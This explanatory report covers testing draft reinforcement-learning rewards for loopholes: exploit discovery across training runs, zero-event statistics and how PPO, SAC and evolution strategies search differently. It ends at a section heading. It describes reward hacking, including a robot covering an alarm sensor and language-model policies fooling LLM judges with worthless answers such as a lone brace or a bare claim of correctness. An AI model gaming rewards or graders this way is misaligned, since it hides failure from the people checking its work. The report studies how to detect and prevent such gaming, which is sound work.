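# How many training runs, and which algorithms, it takes to find loopholes in a draft reward

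## What a training run can show about a draft reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a simulated building, a video game or a set of mathematics problems, and receives a number, the reward, for what happens there. It chooses its actions according to a policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. The learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to raise the average return.

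A training run is one full execution of that process, from a starting policy to a final one. Its seed is a number that fixes the random choices in the run. Its configuration is everything else: the algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a common one), the algorithm's settings, the starting policy and the length of training. Ten runs with the same configuration but different seeds can end in ten different policies.

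A reward is often a poor proxy for what its designers want. A draft reward is a reward function still under test, which the designers have written by hand or compiled from a formal specification. A loophole is a flaw in the draft that lets unintended behaviour score highly, and an exploit is a behaviour that a policy has learned and that uses a loophole. A reward can therefore have a loophole that no policy has yet learned to use.

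The designers of a boiler-room robot might require it to eventually inspect the boiler whenever the alarm sounds. If the robot can reach the alarm sensor, it can cover it. Then no alarm registers, no inspection is ever due, and the robot scores perfectly without looking at the boiler.

### From a requirement to a reward

In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the requirement is G(alarm → F inspect), where G means "at every step" and F, or "eventually", means "at this step or a later one". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that nobody can observe a breach of an "eventually" requirement at any particular moment, because the inspection may still happen later. Training episodes end, so Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, uses a version of the logic for finite sequences, in which "eventually"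 means "before the episode ends".

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual route from formula to reward. For the robot it goes like this:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks what has happened so far. Two states are enough here, "nothing owed" and "inspection owed". An alarm without an inspection moves the machine to "inspection owed", and an inspection moves it back.
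2. Combine the automaton with the environment, so that the learner's situation includes the automaton's state. Without this the reward would depend on history that the learner cannot see, such as an alarm ten steps ago.
3. Attach rewards. In the simplest scheme the robot receives 1 if the episode ends in "nothing owed" and 0 otherwise, which makes its average score equal to the probability that the formula holds. *Skill Machines* (2022) describes a variant with a reward of 1 on each accepting transition of the automaton.
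4. Run a standard learning algorithm on the result.

The automaton also needs a labelling function, code that determines which of the formula's terms are true in each state. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) criticise most work for treating this function as a black box, which they call error-prone. The boiler room's labelling function has such an error, because it reads the sensor when the designers meant the bell.

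Translating the formula into a reward can also introduce faults. Alur and colleagues prove that some temporal-logic formulas cannot be translated faithfully into discounted rewards without changing the environment. Short episodes with a single reward at the end avoid that problem, so only the gap between formula and intent remains in the example.

### Why the formula can hold while the intent fails

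An "if A then B" statement is true whenever A is false. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. In their payoff table, three of the four cases are equally good, and the only bad one is where the condition holds and the promised result fails.

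A controller can exploit a loophole without any learning. Reactive synthesis tools compute a controller directly from a formula, and *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes applying one to a maze of six cells with two robots. The controlled robot had to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. The tool produced a controller that parked its robot where the other one needed to go and left it there forever. This made the assumption false, so the formula was satisfied. The paper describes such controllers as satisfying "the letter of the specification but not its intent".

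Suppose an episode in the boiler room lasts 50 steps, the bell rings once at a random step, and the robot's dock is next to the sensor and five steps from the boiler.

| Policy | Average draft reward | Share of bells followed by an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the dock, walk to the boiler when the alarm registers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wait beside the boiler, inspect at once | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cover the sensor, stay at the dock | 1.00 | 0.00 |

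The robot that answers from the dock loses a tenth of its score because a bell in the last five steps leaves it no time to respond. The exploit, covering the sensor, scores higher and ties with the best honest policy, so which of these two a run learns depends on what the learner happens to try. Covering the sensor takes one action while the honest policy requires a walk, which if anything favours the exploit.

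### The test, step by step

The basic protocol comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which built nine flawed rewards across four environments, trained agents on each one and evaluated them on the true reward. The protocol has five steps when used to test a draft reward.

**Training on the draft alone.** The measure of intent must stay out of training, because if the learner can earn reward from it, it becomes part of the draft and the designers lose their independent check. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) train a policy to answer mathematics problems, with a language model judge as the only source of reward. A rule-based checker, which the policy never sees, records whether each answer is right.

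Somebody watches what the high-scoring policies do. For the robot, this means replaying episodes as well as reading the score of 1.00.

The designers can compare them with the measure of intent, which here is the share of real bells followed by an inspection. They read this share from the simulator's record of the bell.

**Repair the reward.** They might define "alarm" by the bell itself, or add the clause "never cover the sensor".

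**Repeat.** The repaired reward is a new draft, and the robot may now find the switch that cuts the bell's power.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, carried out one round of this in an environment similar to the boiler room. A cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid can carry four pieces of dirt to a bin or cover them with a rug, and a simple sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's reward, the final policy scored 23, used the rug twice and delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still holding dirt when the episode ends. The new policy also scored 23, but it never used the rug and delivered two of the four pieces.

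That looks like a successful repair, with two reservations. The paper still records one unit of penalty for the new policy. Since the policy covered nothing, it must have picked up a piece of dirt and kept it, which is the other exploit the penalty was meant to stop. The training configuration also changed along with the reward. The second run lasted 800 episodes and drew half of each batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

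After a repair, training also tends to find another exploit. The judges that Lyu and colleagues study accept certain worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace. In four repeated runs, the researchers patched the reward with a rule rejecting one such pattern, and all four still ended in an exploit. In two runs, the original exploit returned because the patch had closed a different flaw. In the other two, the patch blocked the original exploit, but another pattern took over, 10 training steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) makes this cycle part of training by turning each successful exploit into a new patch and then continuing to train.

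The designers would like to rule out the whole family with one clause, such as "the robot must always leave the alarm able to sound". Majumdar and colleagues show why this is difficult. Such a clause concerns what could still happen from each point in an episode, but the record of an episode contains only what did happen. The clause therefore can't be translated into a formula that is checked against that record, and designers resort to naming exploits one at a time.

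A clean run after a repair is also weaker evidence than it looks. The robot that waits beside the boiler satisfies both the draft formula and the stricter one with the added clause, so it is optimal under both rewards. Bacchiani proves that, for rewards of this kind, if a stricter formula implies a looser one, any policy that satisfies the stricter one with certainty is optimal for both. The designers might therefore have got the same robot from the unrepaired draft with a different seed.

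### Discovery and detection

A test can miss a loophole in two ways. Either no run learns the exploit, which is a failure of discovery, or a run learns it and nobody notices, which is a failure of detection. If *p* is the chance that one run of a given configuration learns an exploit, and *d* is the chance that the testers notice an exploit that a run has learned, then one run exposes the loophole with probability *p* × *d*. For example, if a fifth of runs learn to cover the sensor and the testers catch half of those runs, one run in ten exposes the loophole. A clean result alone cannot show whether the run didn't learn the exploit or the testers missed it.

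Exploits are hard to detect because they don't always have unusual scores. Osei compared two hand-written policies, one that hid dirt and one that delivered it, on 20 random layouts. The sensor gave the hiding policy 24.0 and the delivering policy 23.9, but the true delivery counts were 0 and 3.6.

Averages of the true reward can also mislead. Pan and colleagues trained agents in the Atari game Riverraid with a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks did better on both rewards, and the summary of results lists no misalignment for the training reward. But some agents had found a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game keeps running. Pan and colleagues found this by looking at the agents' behaviour, and the trend across network sizes would not have revealed it.

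For rewards that come from formulas, Bacchiani offers a more mechanical check, which is to replace "inspect" in the formula with something impossible and see whether a successful episode still satisfies it. For the boiler room, the requirement becomes "the alarm never registers". The robot with the covered sensor still passes, so inspection played no part in its success. The robot beside the boiler fails, so inspection did matter to its success. Passing doesn't prove an exploit, since a robot would also pass on a night when nothing set off the alarm. In Bacchiani's version of the benchmark Taxi, where a maintenance warning obliges the driver to visit a certain location, every learned policy satisfied the formula and none ever triggered the warning. The policies may be good, but their success is no evidence of what they would do after a warning. When a policy could have exercised a clause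 but didn't, Bacchiani advises adding scenarios that force the trigger. For the robot, that would mean starting some test episodes with the alarm already registered.

Testers can also check their procedure against a known flaw. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepts every answer outside the required format, and confirmed that training found the flaw from step 150 onwards. This shows that the set-up can find and record an easy exploit, but it doesn't give a value of *d* for unfamiliar ones. The detectors in their set-up cover 14 known families of worthless answers.

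### What a seed changes and what it leaves fixed

| Changes with the seed | Stays fixed when only the seed changes |
|---|---|
| Initial weights, where the network or a part of it starts from random values | The draft reward and its labelling function |
| Actions or answers that the policy samples during training | The algorithm and its settings |
| Order of the data and choice of training batches | A saved model that serves as the starting policy |
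| Random events in the environment | The environment's rules and the available actions |
| | The length of training |

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured several of these influences separately. They trained groups of five agents on the Atari game Breakout, letting one source of randomness vary at a time. With every source controlled, the five runs were identical. When only the initial weights differed, the standard deviation of the final scores was 44% of their mean, and when only the exploratory actions differed it was 17%. With only five runs per group, these estimates are rough. Scores diverge because a small early difference changes what the agent experiences, and so what it learns from next. Fixing the seed does not remove all variation. Rounding differences on the graphics processor produced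 a standard deviation of 12% of the mean, and the same program with the same seeds gave different learning curves on two machines.

Papers use "seed" to mean different things, so their seed counts may not be comparable. In *DAGent* (2026), a paper on research agents, the seed changes only the data order and the initial weights of an adapter, a small trainable addition to a fixed model. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, each seed also has its own starting policy, so this report counts their three seeds as three configurations. *SimHack* (2026) separates seeds from configurations. One of its two collections of runs covers 31 settings of variables such as data order and learning rate, and the other has 10 independent seeds for each model.

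Running more seeds does not make up for a narrow configuration. If the robot's simulator has no action for covering the sensor, *p* is zero for every seed. The starting policy can matter as much as the available actions. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to click on the right part of a screen, applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to an early and a late checkpoint of one model. Performance on unfamiliar screens improved for one checkpoint and worsened for the other.

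### Two conclusions from a clean test

If several runs of the same configuration finish and the testers find no exploit, that is evidence that the configuration seldom finds one, provided that the testers would have recognised it. The more clean runs there are, the lower the rate they can support. However, no number of clean runs can establish that the reward has no loophole, because that is a claim about every policy the robot could follow, including those that no run came near. A single exploit would be enough to refute it.

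In their control runs, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy against their most vulnerable judge three times, for 300 steps each. That judge accepts one kind of worthless answer, a bare assertion that the solution is correct, on 90% of problems, yet none of the runs produced an exploit. They then changed the starting policy, but not the judge, by planting worthless answers in a short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. All three matching runs ended in an exploit. It would have been right to conclude from the control runs that their starting policy seldom exploits the judge within 300 steps, but wrong to conclude that the judge was sound. Another run, from an unaltered starting policy against a different judge with known flaws, shows why exploits can fail to appear. Only 5 of its 76,800 sampled answers belonged to any of the known families, so training had almost nothing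 to reinforce.

The stronger conclusion needs a method that covers all behaviours at once. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives an example from synthesis, where a program can examine every position in a finite model. After a change to one robot's specification, the analysis showed that the robot could no longer force its environment to break an assumption from any position. This rules out one kind of loophole completely, which training runs cannot do, but only within the model. If the designers of the boiler room forgot to model the sensor's cover, neither the analysis nor any training run in the same simulator will reveal a loophole that involves it.

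## How many runs it takes to find a rare exploit

Suppose that every run of a configuration has the same chance *p* of learning an exploit, that the runs are independent, and that the testers notice every exploit. One run misses with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so *n* runs all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − (1 − p)^n

To find the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of discovery, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

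n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Discovery probability *p* | Runs for a 95% chance of discovery | Chance that ten runs all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 59 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 90% |

For small *p*, 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* runs, so an exploit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, applies the same arithmetic to a rate of one in a thousand, which takes 2,995 trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% has a smaller effect, increasing the number of runs at *p* = 0.1 from 29 to 44.

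The average number of runs it takes to find an exploit is a poor guide to how many runs a test needs. An exploit that appears in a tenth of runs takes ten runs to find on average, but more than a third of ten-run tests miss it.

If the testers notice only a share *d* of the exploits that runs learn, *p* × *d* replaces *p* in both formulas. If a fifth of the boiler-room runs learn to cover the sensor and the testers catch half of those, the test needs 29 runs instead of 14. Halving *d* roughly doubles the number of runs needed. This substitution assumes that the testers' misses are also independent from run to run, as when they replay a random sample of episodes that sometimes leaves out the exploit. If the replay camera never shows the sensor, *d* is zero in every run, and adding runs won't help the testers find the exploit.

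### What a clean result rules out

The same formula also works backwards. After *n* clean runs, the designers can ask which values of *p* would have made such a result unlikely. A clean result has a probability below 5% whenever (1 − p)^n is below 0.05, which happens when *p* is above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound.

| Clean runs | Exact upper bound on *p* | Rule of three, 3/n |
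|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The last column uses a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Since ln(0.05) is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small, the condition n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) becomes n × p = 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, but only for series of more than 30 patients. Most tests of a draft reward have fewer runs than that, so the exact bound is the better choice.

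Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell Hanley and Lippman-Hand's main example. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, so the new agent's record is compatible with a serious reaction rate twelve times that of the old one.

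If *p* were above the bound, more than 95% of tests would find an exploit. This does not mean that *p* has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the designers had reason to believe before the test. The bound is also not an estimate of *p*, which may be zero.

A few clean runs look like weak evidence against an exploit. Lyu and colleagues trained three control runs against their most vulnerable judge, and all three were clean, but that result rules out only a chance above 63% that a given run finds an exploit.

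In these formulas, *n* is the number of training runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies that are already trained, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show with 90% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 5%. Those episodes all test one policy, so they count as a single run when testing the draft reward. Watching more of them raises *d* but leaves *n* at 1.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, shows how much an upper limit can depend on what is counted as a unit. None of 20 components set off a false alarm, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each operating regime gives 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, even though it adds no new components. The protocol bases its safety verdict on the 20 components and uses the finer count only as description.

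### From a bound to a degree of belief

Designers who want to estimate the probability that their reward is sound need a prior probability to start from. Suppose they think the draft is equally likely to have no loophole or to have one that a fifth of runs would learn. The probability that ten runs all fail to learn an exploit is 1 if there is no loophole and 0.107 if there is one, so ten clean runs lower the chance of a loophole from 50% to about 10%. If only a hundredth of runs would learn the loophole, ten clean runs lower the chance from 50% to just 47%.

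Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests of language models, where each trial is a prompt. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces a harmful result if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if the model is acceptable. A clean sheet over *n* trials multiplies the odds of danger by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

If an exploit's rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 prompts with no exploit multiply the odds in favor of the higher rate by only 0.77. Even with rates of 1% and 0.5%, it takes 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold. A designer faces this kind of comparison after a repair that may have halved an exploit's frequency without removing it, and a short clean test cannot distinguish the halved rate from the original.

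Kaur's formula also shows that one better trial can provide more evidence than many extra ones. In an invented example, one clean trial of a procedure with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If both rates are 0.9, a clean trial provides no evidence. For a draft reward, this favours runs that are likely to learn an exploit if one exists, and testers who seldom raise false alarms. Kaur adds that when a harm is too rare to detect with any practical number of trials, the same kind of test can detect it only if detection is made more sensitive.

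The choice of prior, or starting belief, matters most when there are few runs. Winkler and colleagues compare several priors that statisticians regard as neutral. After ten clean trials, these priors give 95% upper limits ranging from almost zero to 24%. They advise using real background knowledge instead. For the contrast agent, they start from the old agent's risk and allow a 5% chance that the new one is more than five times worse. The upper limit after 167 patients is then 0.11%, a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives. Designers who found loopholes in nearly all their earlier drafts would have good reason to start from a much more pessimistic prior.

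Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as an input to another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder came to 1.8% when the test's false-positive rate was set by the rule of three, and 5.3% when it was set to the average rate from a prior based on expert advice. Using the upper bound had made a real illness look about a third as likely. Testers with an automatic exploit detector can make the same mistake at its first alarm if they assume the highest false-alarm rate that its record allows. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several upper bounds can mislead in the other direction, because the pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5%.

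### When runs share a configuration

This section has so far assumed that *p* is known for a single configuration. In practice, designers rarely know whether their configuration can find the loophole at all.

Let half of all configurations have p = 0.4 and the other half p = 0. A run of a randomly chosen configuration finds the exploit with probability 0.2. Someone who treated ten runs as independent trials at that rate would expect to miss with probability 0.8^10, or 0.11. If all ten runs use one configuration, though, the true figure is

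0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6^10 = 0.50

Half the time, the designers pick a configuration that cannot find the exploit, so all ten runs miss it. Drawing a new configuration for each run brings the chance of missing the exploit back down to 0.11, because each run then has an independent 0.2 chance of finding it. Using a few configurations, with several runs of each, gives a chance between these two.

| Plan for ten runs | Chance that all ten miss |
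|---|---|
| 1 configuration, 10 seeds | 0.50 |
| 2 configurations, 5 seeds each | 0.29 |
| 5 configurations, 2 seeds each | 0.15 |
| 10 configurations, 1 seed each | 0.11 |

The advantage of drawing a new configuration for each run doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The miss probability (1 − *p*)^n is a convex function of *p*, so its average over several values of *p* is never below its value at the average *p*. Repeating one randomly drawn configuration gives the first miss probability, and drawing a new one for each run gives the second. The two are equal only when all configurations have the same *p* or when there is only one run.

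In the example, after ten clean runs of one configuration, the probability that the designers chose a blind one has risen from 50% to over 99%. The exact bound of 26% is also correct for that configuration. But if a colleague trains on the same reward with a different configuration, there is still a 50% chance that p = 0.4.

Varying the configurations helps only when the designers don't know which ones work. If they already knew which configurations had p = 0.4, they should run only those, and ten runs would miss the exploit with probability 0.006. Runs of configurations that learn nothing useful would be wasted.

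Adding configurations helps less if they share blind spots. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something common to every configuration, such as a simulator without an action for covering the sensor, makes the exploit impossible to learn. If ten fresh configurations would all miss a learnable exploit with probability 0.11, their overall chance of missing is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.11, or about 0.38. Adding more configurations cannot lower this below 0.3.

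For this reason, *R-BED* works with the full range of possibilities rather than assuming independence without evidence. If two configurations would miss a loophole with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and their misses are independent, both miss with probability 0.02. If nobody knows how the misses are related, that probability could be anything from 0 to 0.1. At 0.1, the weaker configuration misses every time the stronger one does, so it adds nothing to the search.

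Published run counts can also overstate the number of independent trials. Lyu and colleagues trained their 33 main runs from only three starting policies with planted worthless answers, reusing them across judges and sets of problems. They therefore also report results by starting policy, and warn that their intervals for individual judges are wide. A designer who found no exploit in 33 runs of that kind could not apply the 9% bound for 33 independent trials to a fourth starting policy.

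### Several loopholes at once

A reward may have several loopholes, and a test that finds one leaves the designers wondering how many remain. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch animals and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gives an answer that he credits largely to Alan Turing. If a sample of N animals contains n₁ species that appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately

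n₁ / N

One way to see why is to imagine shuffling the sample and checking whether the last animal belongs to a species not seen earlier. It does exactly when its species appears only once in the sample. The share of such animals is n₁/N, so the next animal drawn should have about that chance of belonging to a new species.

For a draft reward, each run takes the place of an animal and each type of exploit the place of a species. Suppose 20 independent runs in the boiler room end like this:

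| Behaviour of the final policy | Runs |
|---|---|
| No exploit | 9 |
| Covers the alarm sensor | 6 |
| Cuts the bell's power | 3 |
| Ends the episode before the bell can ring | 1 |
| Bumps the boiler, which the simulator counts as an inspection | 1 |

Two types appear exactly once, so the chance that run 21 shows a new type is about 2/20, or 10%. The designers would be unwise to stop searching after repairing these four flaws. If the last two types had each appeared four times, the estimate would have been zero.

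That estimate of zero would be no more conclusive than the zero in a clean test. According to Good, the method is more applicable the larger n₁ is, and two singletons are very few. The estimate is also zero when none of the 20 runs shows an exploit, but the exact bound still allows 14%.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, show how to put an upper bound on the chance that the next run brings a new type. This chance can only fall as testers collect more types, so a long stretch without a new one is evidence that the chance is now low. Suppose the boiler-room testers had decided in advance to treat their first ten runs as a warm-up, and all four types had appeared by the end of it. The other ten runs brought nothing new, so the formula for ten clean runs gives a bound of 26%, compared with an estimate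 of 10%. This bound is valid only if the testers choose the end of the warm-up before seeing the results. Li and colleagues remove this restriction by taking a weighted average over all possible starting points, which gives a bound that stays valid whenever the testers decide to stop.

Tight bounds on the chance of an unseen failure take a lot of data. Li and colleagues tried their method on recorded sessions of coding agents, with 538 categories of failure. At first, a session had about a 15% chance of showing an unseen failure. With perfect labels, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10%. Training runs cost far more than such sessions, though a reward with only a few loopholes would need fewer of them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies a stricter version of Good's idea to the data behind machine-learning systems. It estimates how often a system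 will meet situations that appear too few times in the data or not at all.

Imperfect detection distorts this estimate too, because a type of exploit that nobody notices is never counted. Li and colleagues correct for an unreliable automatic labeller by checking a random share of its labels. In one version, this reduced the number of checked labels from 3,045 to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. Every real failure must have some chance of being checked, or the labeller could miss a whole category indefinitely.

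The estimate also depends on what the testers count as one type of exploit. If they count covering the sensor with a cloth and covering it with a bucket as separate types, they get more singletons and a higher estimate. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not prevent it. Designers could likewise count two exploits as one type if a single repair would stop both.

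Good's method assumes that a species' chance of appearing stays the same from draw to draw. Training breaks this assumption because a policy that has learned a high-reward exploit soon tries little else. Lyu and colleagues describe exploitation within a run as winner-take-all, with one or two exploits per run.

Suppose the boiler-room robot always learns to cover the sensor by step 100, and would otherwise learn to cut the bell's power by step 130. All 20 runs end with a covered sensor. There are no singletons, so the estimate is zero, which is correct for another run on the same draft. But once the designers fix the sensor flaw, the robot cuts the power in every run.

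So the estimate applies to the next run on the current draft, but designers usually care about the next run on the repaired draft. There, another exploit may replace the repaired one, as happened in two of the runs that Lyu and colleagues patched. The repaired reward needs new runs, and the old ones no longer count towards its *n*.

Crowding can also hide a second exploit if testers stop a run as soon as they find the first. In three of four further runs with two planted patterns each, Lyu and colleagues saw the second pattern take hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and replace it by step 300. Samples from before one exploit takes over may help, since they can contain attempts at another that later disappears.

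### Many later training runs

Ignoring an exploit that only one run in a hundred learns can be reasonable if the designers intend to train one robot. The risk is greater if a company will use the reward to train a new policy for every building it serves. If each run has probability p of learning the exploit, the chance that at least one of N later runs learns it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula that gives the chance of finding the exploit in N test runs.

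| *p* | Chance that 30 test runs discover the exploit | Chance that at least one of 500 later runs learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 39% |

In the middle row, the test will probably miss the exploit, which will almost certainly appear in use. A clean test also gives little assurance about an equal number of later runs. If p is at its upper bound, (1 − p)^n is 0.05, so another *n* runs would have a 95% chance of producing the exploit. To be 95% confident that N later runs have at most a 10% chance of producing it, the designers would need about 28.4 × N clean test runs, or 2,844 for 100 later runs.

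This calculation uses the highest value of *p* consistent with the test, a practice that Winkler and colleagues criticise. If all values of *p* were equally likely beforehand, then after *n* clean runs the chance that N more would all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 30 clean runs, a further 100 would have a 76% chance of including at least one exploit, compared with near certainty at the upper bound. A uniform prior is a strong assumption, since it gives half its weight to exploits that most runs would learn. A prior concentrated on low values of *p* would give a lower figure.

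When later runs use different configurations, each has its own probability of finding the exploit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the corresponding formula for prompts to a language model, in which the chance of at least one bad output is one minus the product of each prompt's chance of a good output. Much of the total risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to produce a bad output, so a low average can conceal most of it. The same would hold for a reward that is safe with nearly every configuration but reliably exploited with one.

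Jones and colleagues can forecast such rare cases because they measure each prompt's probability of producing a bad output, even when none of its sampled outputs is bad. They take the ten highest values in a small test, fit a line to them on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend it to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. In many of these tests, one pass through the model gives the probability of a given output. A training run shows only whether an exploit was found, so estimating *p* for a single configuration takes many runs.

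Their forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. For a reward, the corresponding assumption is that later training runs use the same setup as the tested ones. If a company switches to a larger network or another algorithm after the test, the bound from the earlier clean runs does not apply to the new setup.

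## How PPO, SAC and evolution strategies search differently

A new configuration improves a search only if it can find exploits that the old one would miss, and an obvious change is the algorithm. PPO, SAC and evolution strategies (ES) all try random variations on the current policy and reinforce the ones that score well. They differ in where they add randomness and in what they do with a successful variation afterwards.

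### The update rules

PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and then estimates how much better each action turned out than expected. This estimate is the advantage, A. For the action at step t, it is roughly

A = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … − V(s_t)

The r terms are rewards, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and V is a second network's prediction of the discounted sum from situation s_t. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, then adjust the policy to maximise the average of

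min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε = 0.2, the best value in the PPO paper's tests, the clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2. Making a good action more likely therefore increases the objective only until the action is 20% more likely than under the old policy. After several passes over the batch, PPO discards it and collects another with the updated policy.

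GRPO adapts this for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its objective as very similar to PPO's, but without the prediction network. Instead, the model writes a group of G answers to one prompt, and answer i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula and applies the same advantage to every token (word fragment) of an answer. If one answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is √(G − 1), or about 2.6 in a group of eight, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all the answers earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing. Training therefore doesn't favor an exploit on a problem the model already solves every time, because the honest answers earn just as much.

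SAC has a different objective, which is to maximise the expected sum of

r_t + α H(π(·|s_t))

H is the entropy of the policy π, which measures how random its choice of action is in state s_t. The temperature α sets the weight given to this randomness. The original version, described in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), stores every step in a replay buffer. It trains a network, Q(s, a), on random samples from the buffer to predict the reward and entropy that follow action a in state s. It then updates the policy towards choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α).

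ES does not evaluate individual actions at all. In the version by Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, each round draws *m* random vectors z_i and adds each one, scaled by σ, to the policy's parameters θ. Each perturbed policy plays an episode and earns a total reward F_i. The update is

θ ← θ + η × (1/(mσ)) × Σ F_i z_i

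where η is the step size. The parameters move towards the perturbations that scored well. PPO and SAC add noise to actions, whereas ES adds it to parameters.

### Twenty identical actions

Suppose the boiler-room robot has four actions and must push the sensor's stiff cover for 20 steps in a row to close it. The reward doesn't change until the cover closes. A policy that picks each action independently and with equal probability has a (1/4)^20 chance, or about one in 1.1 × 10^12, of pushing throughout any given run of 20 steps. A 50-step episode has 31 places where the streak could start, which raises the chance of success to about one in 47 billion per episode. Starting from this policy, PPO would be very unlikely to find the exploit, and so would a version of SAC for discrete actions.

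Parameter noise applies the same perturbation for the whole episode. If the perturbation raises the network's output for "push" above the other three outputs in every situation, a policy that takes the highest output will push at every step. Salimans and colleagues found that in some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks tended to choose one action whatever was on the screen. If 1% of perturbations did this in the boiler room, and the four actions were equally common among them, one perturbation in 400 would close the cover.

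Salimans and colleagues treated these policies as a failure of exploration, which is reasonable if the aim is to play Atari well. They fixed it with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals against a fixed set of sample inputs and makes its choices depend more on what is on the screen. Designers looking for loopholes might want some runs without that fix, because it discourages the policies that would hold the cover down.

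The odds for action noise also depend heavily on details other than the algorithm.

| How the policy chooses actions | Chance of 20 pushes in one try |
|---|---|
| Four equally likely actions, new choice every step | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| Starting policy pushes half the time | 1 in 1 million |
| Starting policy pushes 90% of the time | 1 in 8 |
| Four equally likely actions, each choice held for four steps | 1 in 1,024 |

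Atari researchers commonly hold each choice for several frames. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, hold it for four in most games. With that setting, an ordinary PPO run makes five choices instead of 20, which removes most of its disadvantage here. Partial credit for each push would also help, because PPO could then learn the streak gradually.

### Exploits that need exact parameters

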